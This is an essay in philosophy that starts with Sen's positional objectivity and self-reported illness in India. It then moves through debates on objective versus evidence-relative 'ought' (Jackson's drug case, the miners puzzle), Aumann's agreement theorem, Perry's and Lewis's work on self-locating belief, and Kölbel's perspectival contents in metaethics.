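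A better test is to examine people who say they are well. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic test results. Far more people had high blood pressure or lung disease than said so. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so the internal view has no advantage in detecting it. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a 1995–96 survey that asked older people to rate their health and recorded their disabilities and illnesses. They found that the region where women lived generally affected how they perceived their health. Neither result measures how much of the difference between Kerala and Bihar comes from perception, but both make Sen's explanation more plausible.

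The 2025 survey also depended on what people noticed. According to the official *Note for data user*, respondents identified most ailments themselves, and their readiness to regard a condition as an ailment and report it would "vary across individuals and cultures". For a few diseases, including cancer, diabetes and high blood pressure, interviewers also asked about a medical diagnosis, which people who had never seen a doctor were very unlikely to have.

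Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, reject Sen's explanation. They interviewed 2,311 adults in five Indian states, none of them Kerala or Bihar. Each person imagined living for ten years with a described set of health problems and then said how many years in perfect health would be equally good. An answer of six years gave that state of health a value of 0.6. The average value was 0.152 among the poorest fifth and 0.161 among the richest fifth, and 0.158 among illiterate people and 0.149 among literate people. Neither difference was statistically significant. They concluded that positional objectivity plays no role in how people value health, and that reported illness therefore reflects how ill people really are.

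That conclusion does not follow. The interviewers told people what was wrong with them in the imagined case, so nobody had to notice an illness, which is what Sen's claim is about. If anything, the results support him, because they suggest that rich and poor Indians care about the same health problems to about the same degree, so differences in what they report would have to come from something else. However, the same study found larger differences between states. After allowing for the severity of the problems and for other differences between respondents, people in Tamil Nadu gave values about 0.2 lower than people in Haryana, which is like the difference between giving up four healthy years out of ten and giving up two. We therefore cannot assume that people in Kerala and Bihar value health equally.

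Jyani and colleagues also cite Indian studies in which poorer people reported more illness than richer people, the opposite of what Sen's explanation might lead us to expect. Sen's explanation could still be right, because poor people may overlook a larger share of their illnesses and still report more if they are ill often enough. People's own reports can also be informative. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that in most studies people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die.

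### From what people see to what they do

Suppose two women of fifty, Meera and Sunita, have both become short of breath when they climb a hill. They value their health equally and dislike losing a day's pay equally. For each of them, successful treatment would be worth 100 units, while a visit to the clinic would cost 10. To keep the example simple, suppose that a visit leads to successful treatment if the cause is a treatable disease and does nothing otherwise. Each woman ought to go, by her own lights, if

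(her estimate of the chance that she has a treatable disease) × 100 > 10.

Meera lives in a town where several neighbours have had treatment for lung disease. She thinks the chance is 40 per cent, which makes the expected benefit 40 units, so she goes. In Sunita's village almost every woman over fifty gets breathless on the hill, and people call it age. Sunita thinks the chance is 5 per cent, which makes the expected benefit 5 units, so she stays at home.

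They judge by the same standard, but they have seen different things, so they form different beliefs and make different choices. Real behaviour is consistent with this, though it has other causes too. *Kerala's healthcare paradox* (The South First, 2026) reports that Keralans went into hospital at more than three times the national rate in the 2025 survey. We would expect some difference even if people everywhere judged their symptoms the same way, because Kerala's population is older and hospitals are more available there.

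Suppose Meera visits Sunita and tells her that doctors in the town often find lung disease in women with the same complaint. If Sunita comes to think that her own chance is also 40 per cent, she will go to the clinic without having changed her values. The women chose differently because they had seen different things, and the difference in their choices disappears when they compare what they have seen.

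Sunita may have been reasonable to stay at home, given what she knew. Whether someone ought to do what is best on her evidence or what is best in fact is a separate question. But if she has lung disease, her belief that she was just getting old was false. The argument that shared values settle the verdict allows for such mistakes, so her case does not show that two verdicts can both remain correct once everyone has the facts.

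What a person regards as normal affects whether they can safely decide for someone else. If Meera fell ill and asked Sunita to decide whether she should see a doctor, Sunita might keep her at home even though they share the same values. Meera would need to know what Sunita regards as normal as well as what she values.

We also can't count on people to correct each other in practice. If nobody in the village goes to the clinic, nobody gets a diagnosis, and people keep attributing breathlessness to age. The belief about women and mathematics in Sen's imagined society survives in much the same way, because people who hold it prevent the events that would show it to be false.

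Some differences would remain even if the women shared all their information. If Sunita lived so far from the clinic that a visit cost her 50 units, she should stay at home even if she had a 40 per cent chance of having a treatable disease, and Meera could agree. But the women would still share an aim, like the two people on the beach, only one of whom can swim.

### When a position carries feelings

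Baujard and Gilardone think that, for Sen, positions affect people's sentiments as well as their information. A parent knows more about her child than a stranger does, and she also cares more about what happens to the child, partly because of her place in the family. Sen calls this positional closeness. It can also come from sharing a religion, a nationality or an occupation.

If they are right, comparing positions may not remove every difference. Jones could tell Smith everything he knows about Tommy, and Smith would still not feel towards Tommy as a father does. The feeling is positional in Sen's sense because it does not depend on who Jones is as an individual. Tommy's mother has it too, and most people would have it if they were Tommy's parents.

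But Baujard and Gilardone think that people should examine their feelings in public discussion when a society is deciding what is just, and they do not conclude that Jones and Smith should go on favouring their own sons. They treat closeness as a kind of favouritism that people may have to move beyond, so that in questions of justice a mother would give her own children no greater importance than other people's. They contrast closeness with the responsibility that comes from being able to help. Sen says that a mother has obligations to her child because she can do things for the child that it cannot do for itself, not because she gave birth to it. In Regan's example, each father can help either boy, so this kind of responsibility gives Jones no more reason to help Tommy than to help John, and only closeness distinguishes the two boys.

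Closeness might properly count for a father deciding what to do on a particular afternoon, even if it should not count for a minister designing a health service. Baujard and Gilardone's reading is compatible with this but gives no argument for it. It shows how two people could still differ after sharing all their information, but not that both would be right.

Feelings can mislead people, as observations can. The captain who could not bring himself to hang a gentleman's son probably felt what most people with his upbringing would have felt. A full exchange of information might not have changed that feeling, and he would still have been wrong to act on it. Anyone who doubts that the sun is larger than the moon can watch an eclipse, but no similar observation can show that Jones may act on his feeling for Tommy while the captain may not act on his respect for birth.

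## A doctor who lacks a fact that her colleague knows

Sunita stayed at home because she thought her breathlessness was probably just due to age. If she had lung disease, did she do what she ought to have done? Philosophers usually approach this question through a medical example that Frank Jackson published in 1991, in which a doctor has good evidence and reasons well, yet knows that the drug she chooses is not the best one.

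In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) quotes the case of Jill, a physician whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint but will not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death 0, and drug A is certain to bring partial relief. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure. To find a drug's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Jill's colleague Anna has the same values but knows that C is the cure.

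| Drug | Value if B cures | Value if C cures | Expected value for Jill | Expected value for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

By the same standard, Jill should choose A and Anna should choose C.

These numbers make the dangerous drugs look somewhat better than they should. A doctor who used them would give John drug C as soon as she was more than 90 per cent sure that it was the cure, so she might accept almost a 10 per cent risk of killing him to clear up a skin complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* scores death at −100, which raises the threshold to 95 per cent, but most patients would want their doctor to be much surer than that.

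Jill has to consider how much better or worse each outcome would be, as well as which drug is most likely to be the best. Drugs B and C each have a 50 per cent chance of being the best and drug A has none, so choosing by likelihood alone would rule out A.

For this reason, two people who rank outcomes in the same order may still choose differently when they are uncertain. Imagine another doctor who also puts a cure first, partial relief second and death last, but who values partial relief at only 40. At even odds she would gamble on B or C, because the gamble has an expected value of 50. If she and Jill both knew which drug was the cure, they would both choose it. People who have only made decisions together when they knew the facts may therefore not know whether they share an evaluative standard.

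### Ten miners in one of two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) discusses a case with the same structure, which goes back to Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is coming. We do not know which shaft they are in, and we have enough sandbags to block only one. If we block their shaft, they all live. If we block the other shaft, all the water goes into theirs and they all drown. If we block neither, both shafts half fill and only the miner lowest down drowns.

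| Action | Survivors if the miners are in the east shaft | Survivors if they are in the west shaft | Expected survivors at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the east shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block the west shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Given our evidence, we should block neither shaft. But we know before we choose that this is not in fact the best option, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save all ten instead of nine. Sunita could hope that staying at home was in fact the best choice, but we can't hope that about leaving both shafts open.

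The case also raises a logical puzzle. If the miners are in the east shaft, we ought to block the east shaft. If they are in the west shaft, we ought to block the west shaft. They are in one or the other. It seems to follow that there is a shaft we ought to block, although we have just concluded that we ought to block neither. To solve the puzzle, Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the general validity of modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". On their account, "if the miners are in the east shaft, we ought to block it" concerns what would be best if we added the miners' location to our information. So if the miners are in the east shaft but we don't know it, it doesn't follow that we ought to block that shaft. Other philosophers think they can solve the puzzle without giving up such a basic rule.

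### All the facts or the available evidence

Objectivists hold that what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not she knows them. G. E. Moore and Peter Graham are objectivists, and so was Judith Jarvis Thomson for most of her career. On their view, Jill ought to give C. Perspectivists, including Michael Zimmerman, Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, hold that it depends on the person's perspective, and on their view Jill ought to give A. Some perspectivists have defined that perspective as what the person actually believes, but Kiesewetter prefers to define it as the evidence available to her. Otherwise, people could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth despite overwhelming evidence.

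Derek Parfit and several others distinguish senses of "ought", which would mean that Jill ought to give A in one sense and C in another. Kiesewetter accepts that the distinction can be useful but denies that it ends the dispute. Jill can consistently believe that she ought to give A relative to her evidence and C relative to all the facts, but she cannot rationally intend both to give C and not to give it, so she needs a single answer when she asks what she ought to do.

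Objectivists do not want doctors to gamble with their patients' lives. They usually distinguish what Jill ought to do from what she would deserve blame for doing. If she gave C and was lucky, she would have done what she ought to have done but still deserve blame for taking the risk.

Kiesewetter replies that this leaves Jill without guidance. Moore thought that we could act on justified beliefs about what is in fact best, even though those beliefs are sometimes false. But Jill has no justified belief that A is the best drug, since she knows it is not. Worse, an objectivist in her position seems forced to believe that she ought not to give A, because giving the best drug requires withholding A. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, so a rational objectivist would withhold A and take an even chance of killing John.

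In a more recent puzzle about the miners, some philosophers have argued that if we ought to block the east shaft, we also ought to block a shaft, since blocking the east shaft is one way to do that. The same goes for the west shaft. We could then know that we objectively ought to block a shaft, even though doing so would be reckless. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the inference. We might block a shaft by blocking the wrong one, and it is not true that we ought to do something that would kill everybody.

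An objectivist could use this reply against Kiesewetter. Withholding A is less specific than giving C, since Jill could also withhold A by killing John with B. So perhaps Jill can believe that she ought to give whichever drug cures without having to believe that she ought to withhold A. But the objectivist would then have to accept the awkward view that Jill ought to give C instead of A and yet it is false that she ought not to give A. Even if Jill accepted that, she would still not know which drug to give.

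Philosophers disagree about how much the need for guidance proves. Philip Fox argued in 2019 that a theory about what we ought to do must sometimes be able to guide action correctly, and that objectivism never can. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* holds that the argument fails however we read its premise about guidance, and that objectivists can accept what is true in it. The debate continues in Inken Titz's *A Zetetic Approach to Perspectivism* (2025) and Daniele Bruno's *Risk, Recklessness, and Objectivism* (2026).

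Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends a view close to Kiesewetter's, but does not argue for it on the ground that it guides action. Jackson had said that any ethical theory needs "a story from the inside of an agent". Mason points out that an evidence-based theory may not supply one, because what a reasonable person would do on Jill's evidence is no guide to someone who reasons badly. She also discusses Holly Smith's example of a doctor, Harry, who can choose among three treatments. Each might cure his patient, but in the worst case the patient would lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third. Harry does not know any of the probabilities. A colleague who knows them tells him that the treatment that endangers the foot is not the best one on the evidence. Harry might still sensibly choose it, for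 much the same reason that Jill chooses A. Mason notes that the example does not affect a theory based on Harry's own beliefs, but such a theory has to accept those beliefs even if they are crazy.

Both sides agree that C would be better for John and that Jill would be reckless to give it. An objectivist can also advise doctors to maximise expected value, as long as she does not say that they always ought to follow this advice. The two sides disagree about whether Jill's conclusion, "I ought to give A", is true, and this affects the argument that shared values settle the verdict. If objectivists are right, Jill and Anna both ought to give C, and Jill has made a blameless mistake. If perspectivists are right, Jill can correctly conclude that she ought to give A, while Anna can correctly conclude that she ought to give C.

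### "You ought to give C"

Suppose Jill has concluded that she ought to give A. Anna then comes into the room and tells her that she ought to give C. Anna seems to be contradicting Jill, and seems to be right. But Jill seemed to be right too, since A was the only responsible choice given the evidence Jill had.

An objectivist can say that Jill's conclusion was reasonable but false. This fits how people talk, since Jill would naturally answer that Anna is right and that she ought to give C after all. Thomson supported objectivism by observing that when someone asked her what he ought to do, she tried to find out the facts and did not think it was enough to study his beliefs.

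But advisers seldom know everything either. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who does not know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. If we leave both shafts open, the first rush of water will bring down a clay wall, which will seal the east shaft, and the west shaft will flood completely. If we block the west shaft, all the water will go into the east one. If we block the east shaft, the sandbags will eventually give way, half the water will go into each shaft, and one miner will drown whichever shaft they are in. The adviser says we ought to block the east shaft. This is excellent advice, but an objectivist has to call it false, because leaving both shafts open would save all ten miners if they are in the east shaft, and blocking the west shaft would save them all if they are in the west.

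Perspectivists have more trouble with Anna's advice. If "you ought to give C" means that C is best on the evidence Jill has, it is false, and Anna knows it. H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross suggested that the advice becomes true once Anna has given it, because it changes Jill's evidence. "You want to go left at the lights" is similar, since the driver doesn't want to go left until she hears it. Kiesewetter thinks this concedes too much, because Anna's answer would be literally false when she gave it, even though Jill had asked a serious question and Anna knew the relevant fact.

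It also doesn't help much to say that Jill means "on my evidence" and Anna means "on mine". They would then be talking past each other, like someone in Miami who says "it's warm here" and someone in Anchorage who replies "no, it isn't". That explanation worked for Jones and Smith, who did not disagree because each father was talking about what he himself ought to do. But Jill and Anna are both talking about what Jill ought to do. The adviser who understands the water would also need a sense of "ought" that matched neither our evidence nor all the facts, and we could invent further advisers who needed still more senses, a result Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

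On Kiesewetter's own solution, what Jill ought to do at ten past ten depends on the evidence available to her then, not on the evidence she has at ten o'clock, when she thinks about it. If Anna tells her at five past ten, then "you ought to give C" is true when Anna says it, and Jill's earlier conclusion was false. He thinks Jill could recognise this possibility before Anna speaks. If Jill knew that someone in the room could identify the cure, it would be odd for her to announce that she ought to give A. She should say that she does not yet know what she ought to do.

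Kolodny and MacFarlane object that Anna may be unable to get through to Jill. Kiesewetter's answer depends on why:

- If Anna is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A. Anna may regret this, but she should agree.
- If Jill hears Anna but distrusts her for no good reason, she ought to give C, because she is ignoring evidence that is available to her.
- If Jill has good reason to distrust Anna, she ought to give A.
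- If Anna decides to keep quiet, Jill ought to give A, and Anna could truly tell her so.

The last answer sounds wrong. Kiesewetter says that Anna's statement would be true but misleading, since people who tell us what we ought to do usually imply that they are using the best information they can give us. She also ought to tell Jill which drug is the cure. This is reasonable, but his view surprisingly implies that the truth of Jill's belief at ten o'clock can depend on whether Anna later decides to speak, even though Jill's evidence at ten o'clock is the same either way. So he, like an objectivist, has to allow that someone may reason perfectly well from her present evidence and still reach a false conclusion about what she ought to do.

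Some philosophers, including Kolodny and MacFarlane, instead hold that whether an "ought" judgement is true depends on the information of the person assessing it. "Jill ought to give A" would be correct when Jill assesses it and incorrect when Anna does. This explains why Anna disagrees with Jill without talking past her. But, as Kiesewetter objects, it lets incompatible answers to the same practical question each be correct from someone's point of view. It also resembles the appraiser relativism that Winch and Thomas wanted to avoid, although here people differ in their information, not their moral outlook.

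On Kiesewetter's view, if Anna is stuck in another building, both doctors should accept that Jill ought to give A and that Anna ought to give C if she were treating John. They agree about what each of them ought to do, just as Jones and Smith can.

### How far talking can bring them together

When Anna does reach Jill, Jill's choice depends on how much she trusts Anna. Suppose Jill thinks Anna is right about such things 95 per cent of the time. After Anna names C, its expected value for Jill rises from 50 to 95, so Jill gives it. If Jill thought Anna was right only 85 per cent of the time, C would be worth 85 and she would stay with A. Jill would then give John the inferior drug even though she shared Anna's values, had heard everything Anna had to say and was thinking sensibly.

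Jill should also consider whether to ask Anna. A fully reliable answer would let Jill cure John instead of partly relieving his complaint, a gain of 10 units. She should therefore look for Anna if the delay would harm John by less than 10 units, and give him A straight away if it would harm him by more.

Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal, even if they have quite different evidence. A person's prior is the probability she gives to an event before she receives her own evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

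To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Jill's posterior for some event is *q* and Anna's is *r*. Then it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in some set of possibilities, *P*, throughout which Jill's posterior is *q* and Anna's is *r*. Jill's evidence divides *P* into separate parts. The event has probability *q* in every part, so it has probability *q* in *P* as a whole. By the same reasoning about Anna's evidence, it has probability *r* in *P*. Jill and Anna started with the same prior, so the event's probability in *P* is the same for both, and *q* = *r*.

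Aumann illustrates the result with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3, while the other gets tails and thinks it is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many tosses the other had made, they might not agree at once, but Aumann says they would if they kept exchanging their revised estimates.

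The theorem concerns probabilities, but we can extend it to choices. If Jill and Anna both maximise expected value, assign the same values to the outcomes and agree on the probabilities, they must rank the three drugs the same way, so they cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about which is best for John.

Jill and Anna can know each other's estimates and still disagree. This example adapts an abstract one from Aumann to medicine. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, numbered 1 to 4, and a new drug works in 1 and 4. The truth is 1. Jill's test shows her that it is either 1 or 2, so she thinks the chance that the drug works is 1/2. Anna's test shows her only that it is not 4, so she thinks the chance is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But Anna can't rule out 3. If the truth were 3, Jill's test would have shown her that it was either 3 or 4, and she would not have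 known whether Anna's estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

Conversation helps here even though neither doctor tells the other a number she did not know. If Anna announces that her estimate is 1/3, each knows that the other has ruled out 4. If Jill then says that her estimate is still 1/2, Anna can rule out 3, because Jill's estimate would have dropped to 0 if 3 were the case. That leaves Anna with 1 and 2, so she moves to 1/2 as well.

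The condition about priors is harder to justify. Suppose Jill and Anna had the same evidence, but Jill started out 95 per cent sure that B was the cure and Anna started out 95 per cent sure that it was C. Jill would give B, Anna would give C, and neither would learn anything from the other's estimate. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for such a difference. If he was right, whenever two people who share a standard like Jill's disagree about which drug is best, one of them has information the other lacks or has made a mistake. If he was wrong, they could share all their values and evidence and still reasonably choose different drugs.

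Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. He did not think this was conclusive evidence against Harsanyi, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies further assumptions in the proof. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share and that each of them revises it by the standard rule for new evidence. It must also be common knowledge that whenever either of them knows something, she knows that she knows it, and that neither has revised her opinion in response to something false. People with the same priors may be able to agree to disagree if we relax these assumptions, and two busy doctors are unlikely to meet all of them.

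Even when people agree, they may not have used everything they know between them. Suppose that C is the cure if two blood tests give the same result, and B is the cure if they give different results. Jill has seen one test and Anna the other, and knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. Each still thinks that B and C are equally likely, and each knows that the other thinks so. Their estimates are already equal and commonly known, so Aumann's theorem doesn't require either of them to change hers, and both would give John drug A. They could cure him if they told each other their test results instead of their estimates.

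## The shopper with the torn sack and the hiker facing a bear

Once Anna told Jill which drug would cure John, Jill could act on it, because anyone could state and use that fact. But a person may know every fact that others could tell her about a situation and still not know what to do, because she does not know which of the people in it she is.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time around, but he never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

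Perry already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe what he would have put as "I am making a mess". We can't replace "I" with a name or description and still explain why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would also have stopped him. He might have pointed at himself in a mirror without recognizing himself, said truly "he is making a mess", and walked faster to catch the man.

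Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Perry called "I" an essential indexical in this case because the explanation fails without it. "Now" can be essential too. A professor who wants to be on time for a meeting knows all morning that it starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up when he realises that it starts now.

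More reading would not necessarily help. In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), Perry imagines an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he learns from them, he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this place is aisle five, floor six".

### Two hikers and a bear

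The shopper and Lingens each have something to find out, but nobody does in Perry's other case, from the 1977 article. There, Perry is hiking with Betty, and a bear is about to attack him. They both know this and both want him to be safe. Perry rolls up in a ball and keeps as still as possible, while Betty runs for help.

If the bear were about to attack each of them, both would roll up in a ball, although Perry would be thinking about a danger to Perry and Betty about a danger to Betty.

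| Whom the bear is about to attack | Perry's thought | Betty's thought | Do the thoughts concern the same fact? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | "It will attack me" | "It will attack him" | Yes | He rolls up, she runs for help |
| Both of them | "It will attack me" | "It will attack me" | No | Both roll up |

Perry concludes that we have to distinguish what a person believes from the way she believes it, and that the way she believes it explains her behaviour. In the 1979 article he calls the way she believes it her belief state. All the well-meaning shoppers who were ever ready to say "I am making a mess" were in the same belief state, and we would expect each of them to look in their own cart. But each believed that a different shopper was making a mess.

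### Lewis's two gods

Philosophers often represent what someone believes as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. Someone who believes that it rained in Paris yesterday believes that the actual world is one of those in which it did. As she learns more, she can rule out more possible worlds.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argues that this leaves something out. He imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, so they know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something without ruling out any more worlds, because he had already ruled out all but one.

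Gods like these may be hard to imagine, but Lewis also describes an ordinary insomniac. The insomniac knows that he will lie awake all through the night of 13 February 1978, and he knows everything relevant about that night. Yet at 3:49 in the morning he wonders what time it is.

Lewis solves this by dividing the possibilities more finely. Each possibility is a world together with a person in it and a time, or (*w*, *p*, *t*), rather than a world alone. We can call this a centred world, with the person and the time as its centre. Lewis usually says that a believer ascribes a property to himself, but he points out that sets of centred worlds work equally well. The content of the thought "I am on the tallest mountain" is then the set of all (*w*, *p*, *t*) in which *p* is on the tallest mountain in *w* at *t*. The two gods' world belongs to this set when we centre it on the god with the manna,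 but not when we centre it on the other.

This kind of content is perspectival because whether it is correct to believe it depends on who believes it and when. The older kind of content is a special case in which the believer and the time make no difference. For example, "One of the gods throws down manna" is true in their world whichever god we put at the centre.

Lewis thought the theory of rational choice would need very little change. Suppose Lingens works out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is in the Stanford library and has to go down to get out, and the other is in the Widener library at Harvard and has to go up. If getting out is worth 100, staying lost is worth 0, and Lingens is 70 per cent sure he is the one at Stanford, then going down has an expected value of 70 and going up 30. Jill made the same calculation, but she was unsure which drug would cure John. Lingens knows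 there is an amnesiac in each library and is unsure only which one he is. If both men go down, only the one at Stanford escapes, and Lingens cannot say whether that outcome is good for him.

Perry had considered and rejected something similar. The professor in his example might write "My meeting starts now" on the board and believe for hours that this sentence is true for him at noon. When noon comes, he might still believe this and not move. So believing that something is true for a certain person at a certain time is not enough to make the professor go. Lewis can agree, because on his view to believe a content is to place oneself, at that moment, among its centres, and the professor does this only when he thinks "it starts now". Lewis thought Perry's distinction between the fact believed and the belief state worked as well as his own account but was more complicated.

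### Wanting oneself to be safe

Lewis says the same about desires. Suppose the two gods look over their world and want it to be exactly as it is. Neither cares which god he is. If one came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he would not want the world to be any different. Two people could therefore agree completely about how the world should be and still want different things for themselves.

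They could also share a desire and want different things because of it.

| Desire | What satisfies it if Perry has it | What satisfies it if Betty has it |
|---|---|---|
| "That I be safe" | Perry is safe | Betty is safe |
| "That Perry be safe" | Perry is safe | Perry is safe |

In Lewis's terms, the content of the desire "that I be safe" is the set of centred worlds in which the person at the centre is safe. Perry and Betty can share this content, but the desire's object, the person whose safety is wanted, differs between them. The desire "that Perry be safe" has the same object for everyone. Jones and Smith's shared values are like the first desire if they share the rule "help your own child", and like the second if they share a ranking of outcomes.

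Suppose the hikers reach a tree with room for one. If each cares only "that I be safe", they will compete for the tree. If each cares only "that Perry be safe", Betty will help him up. In either case, we could truly say that they have the same values. If Perry let Betty decide who gets the tree because she values her own safety exactly as he values his, she would take it herself.

In the original case, though, both hikers want Perry to be safe, and they act differently because they can help in different ways, like the swimmer and the non-swimmer on the beach. The bear case shows that people may need to know who they are before they can act on a shared aim, but not that they ought to have different aims.

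### Is there anything special about "I"?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that the first person has a special role in explaining action. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), as quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, they set out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion".

One of their arguments, which Ninan (2019) quotes in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, is a new version of the supermarket case. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that Kent is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman but can't find Kent. When he realises that Superman is Kent, he tells Superman to clean up. His behaviour changes because he has a new belief, just as Perry's did, but he would not use "I" to state it. Perhaps Perry's story shows only that we can know someone under one name or description and fail to recognise him under another.

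This does not explain the bear case, where neither hiker is confused about who anyone is. Cappelen and Dever explain the difference in what the hikers do by the actions available to each. Perry can make Perry roll up in a ball. Betty cannot do that, but she can run for help. Each does something useful that they can do, so we do not need to suppose that Perry has a special kind of belief.

Ninan accepts that the supermarket case shows nothing distinctive about "I", but he thinks the bear case does show something distinctive. (In his version a hiker called Al takes Perry's place.) We usually predict what people will do by generalising about anyone with certain beliefs and desires. Perry wants the bear to leave and believes it will if he rolls up in a ball, so we expect him to roll up. Presumably anyone else with the same belief and desire would do so too, other things being equal. But suppose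 Perry's belief is just that a certain fact holds, namely that if Perry rolls up, the bear will leave. Betty also believes this and wants the bear to leave, but she has no reason to roll up. The generalisation works only if we describe the belief as "if *I* roll up, the bear will leave".

Confusion about names does not raise the same difficulty. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man, but someone who wants to see Twain's grave and believes only that Clemens's grave is in Elmira may not go there. She would have gone if she had instead believed "Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira", which is true under the same conditions. But whether Betty thinks of Perry as "you", "Perry" or "the man in the red hat", no belief of hers that is true under the same conditions as his will make her roll up. Ninan thinks that first-person beliefs generally differ from others in this way, though he offers this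 only as a plausible hypothesis.

Cappelen and Dever could offer a different generalisation: anyone who thinks the bear will leave if Perry rolls up, wants it to leave, and is able to make Perry roll up will do so. Betty is then no exception, because she can't make Perry roll up. But this works only if we describe the action as making Perry roll up, since Betty can roll up herself as easily as Perry can. The generalisation also seems to leave out Perry's need to know that he is Perry. Suppose he hits his head and comes to believe that he is Betty. He can still roll up, and he still thinks the bear would leave if Perry did, but he runs for help.

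They might reply that he is simply confused about who is who, like the shopper looking for Clark Kent. But telling that shopper that Clark Kent is Superman could end his confusion. Lewis's gods already know every fact of that kind, and still neither knows which god he is. If their situation is possible, "I am Perry" can express something that no sentence using only names and descriptions can.

The dispute continues. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally had in mind. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls his answer to Cappelen and Dever "devastating". The outcome matters less for ethics than one might expect, because on either account two people who share an aim and all the relevant facts can sensibly act differently.

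### Judgements whose correctness depends on the judge

The thought "I am in danger" mentions the person who thinks it. In *Perspectival representation and fallacies in metaethics*, Kölbel (2018) applies perspectival contents to judgements that don't mention the person making them. Suppose a cat called Apolo tends to amuse Kölbel but would never amuse you. If you both judged that Apolo is amusing, it seems Kölbel would be correct and you would not.

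One explanation is that the two of you would be judging different things. He would be judging that Apolo amuses Kölbel, and you would be judging that Apolo amuses you. This keeps what Kölbel calls the classic conception, on which a content is correct for everyone or for no one. Another explanation is that you both represent the cat in the same way, as amusing, and whether this is correct depends on who is judging and when. Kölbel thinks the choice between these descriptions is largely a matter of convenience, but he also thinks the classic conception has misled philosophers about morality. If representations must by definition be correct for everyone or for no one, anyone who thinks the correctness of a moral judgement depends on the judge has to say that moral judgements do not represent anything.

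This affects a standard objection to non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are closer to desires than to beliefs. Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that we can't explain the meaning of "bad" just by saying that people use it to condemn things. Consider this argument:

1. Gambling is bad.
2. If gambling is bad, getting other people to gamble is bad.
3. So getting other people to gamble is bad.

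Someone who asserts only the second sentence does not condemn gambling. But "bad" has to mean the same thing there as in the first sentence, or the argument would not be valid. Kölbel agrees that non-cognitivists have to explain this. He thinks, though, that it is tempting to go further and reason like this:

1. Classic contents correctly explain how ordinary beliefs combine and which arguments about ordinary facts are valid.
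2. Non-cognitive states do not have classic contents.
3. Moral judgements combine, and support valid arguments, in the same way as ordinary beliefs.
4. What ordinary beliefs and moral judgements have in common should have a single explanation.
5. So moral judgements are not non-cognitive states.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that no single explanation could cover both kinds of judgement if moral judgements were non-cognitive. Kölbel replies that perspectival contents provide such an explanation. On the classic conception, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible world in which its premises are true. Kölbel replaces "possible world" with "centred world". Arguments about ordinary facts remain valid, because their contents do not depend on the centre. The gambling argument is also valid, because nobody could be correct in accepting both premises and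 incorrect in accepting the conclusion.

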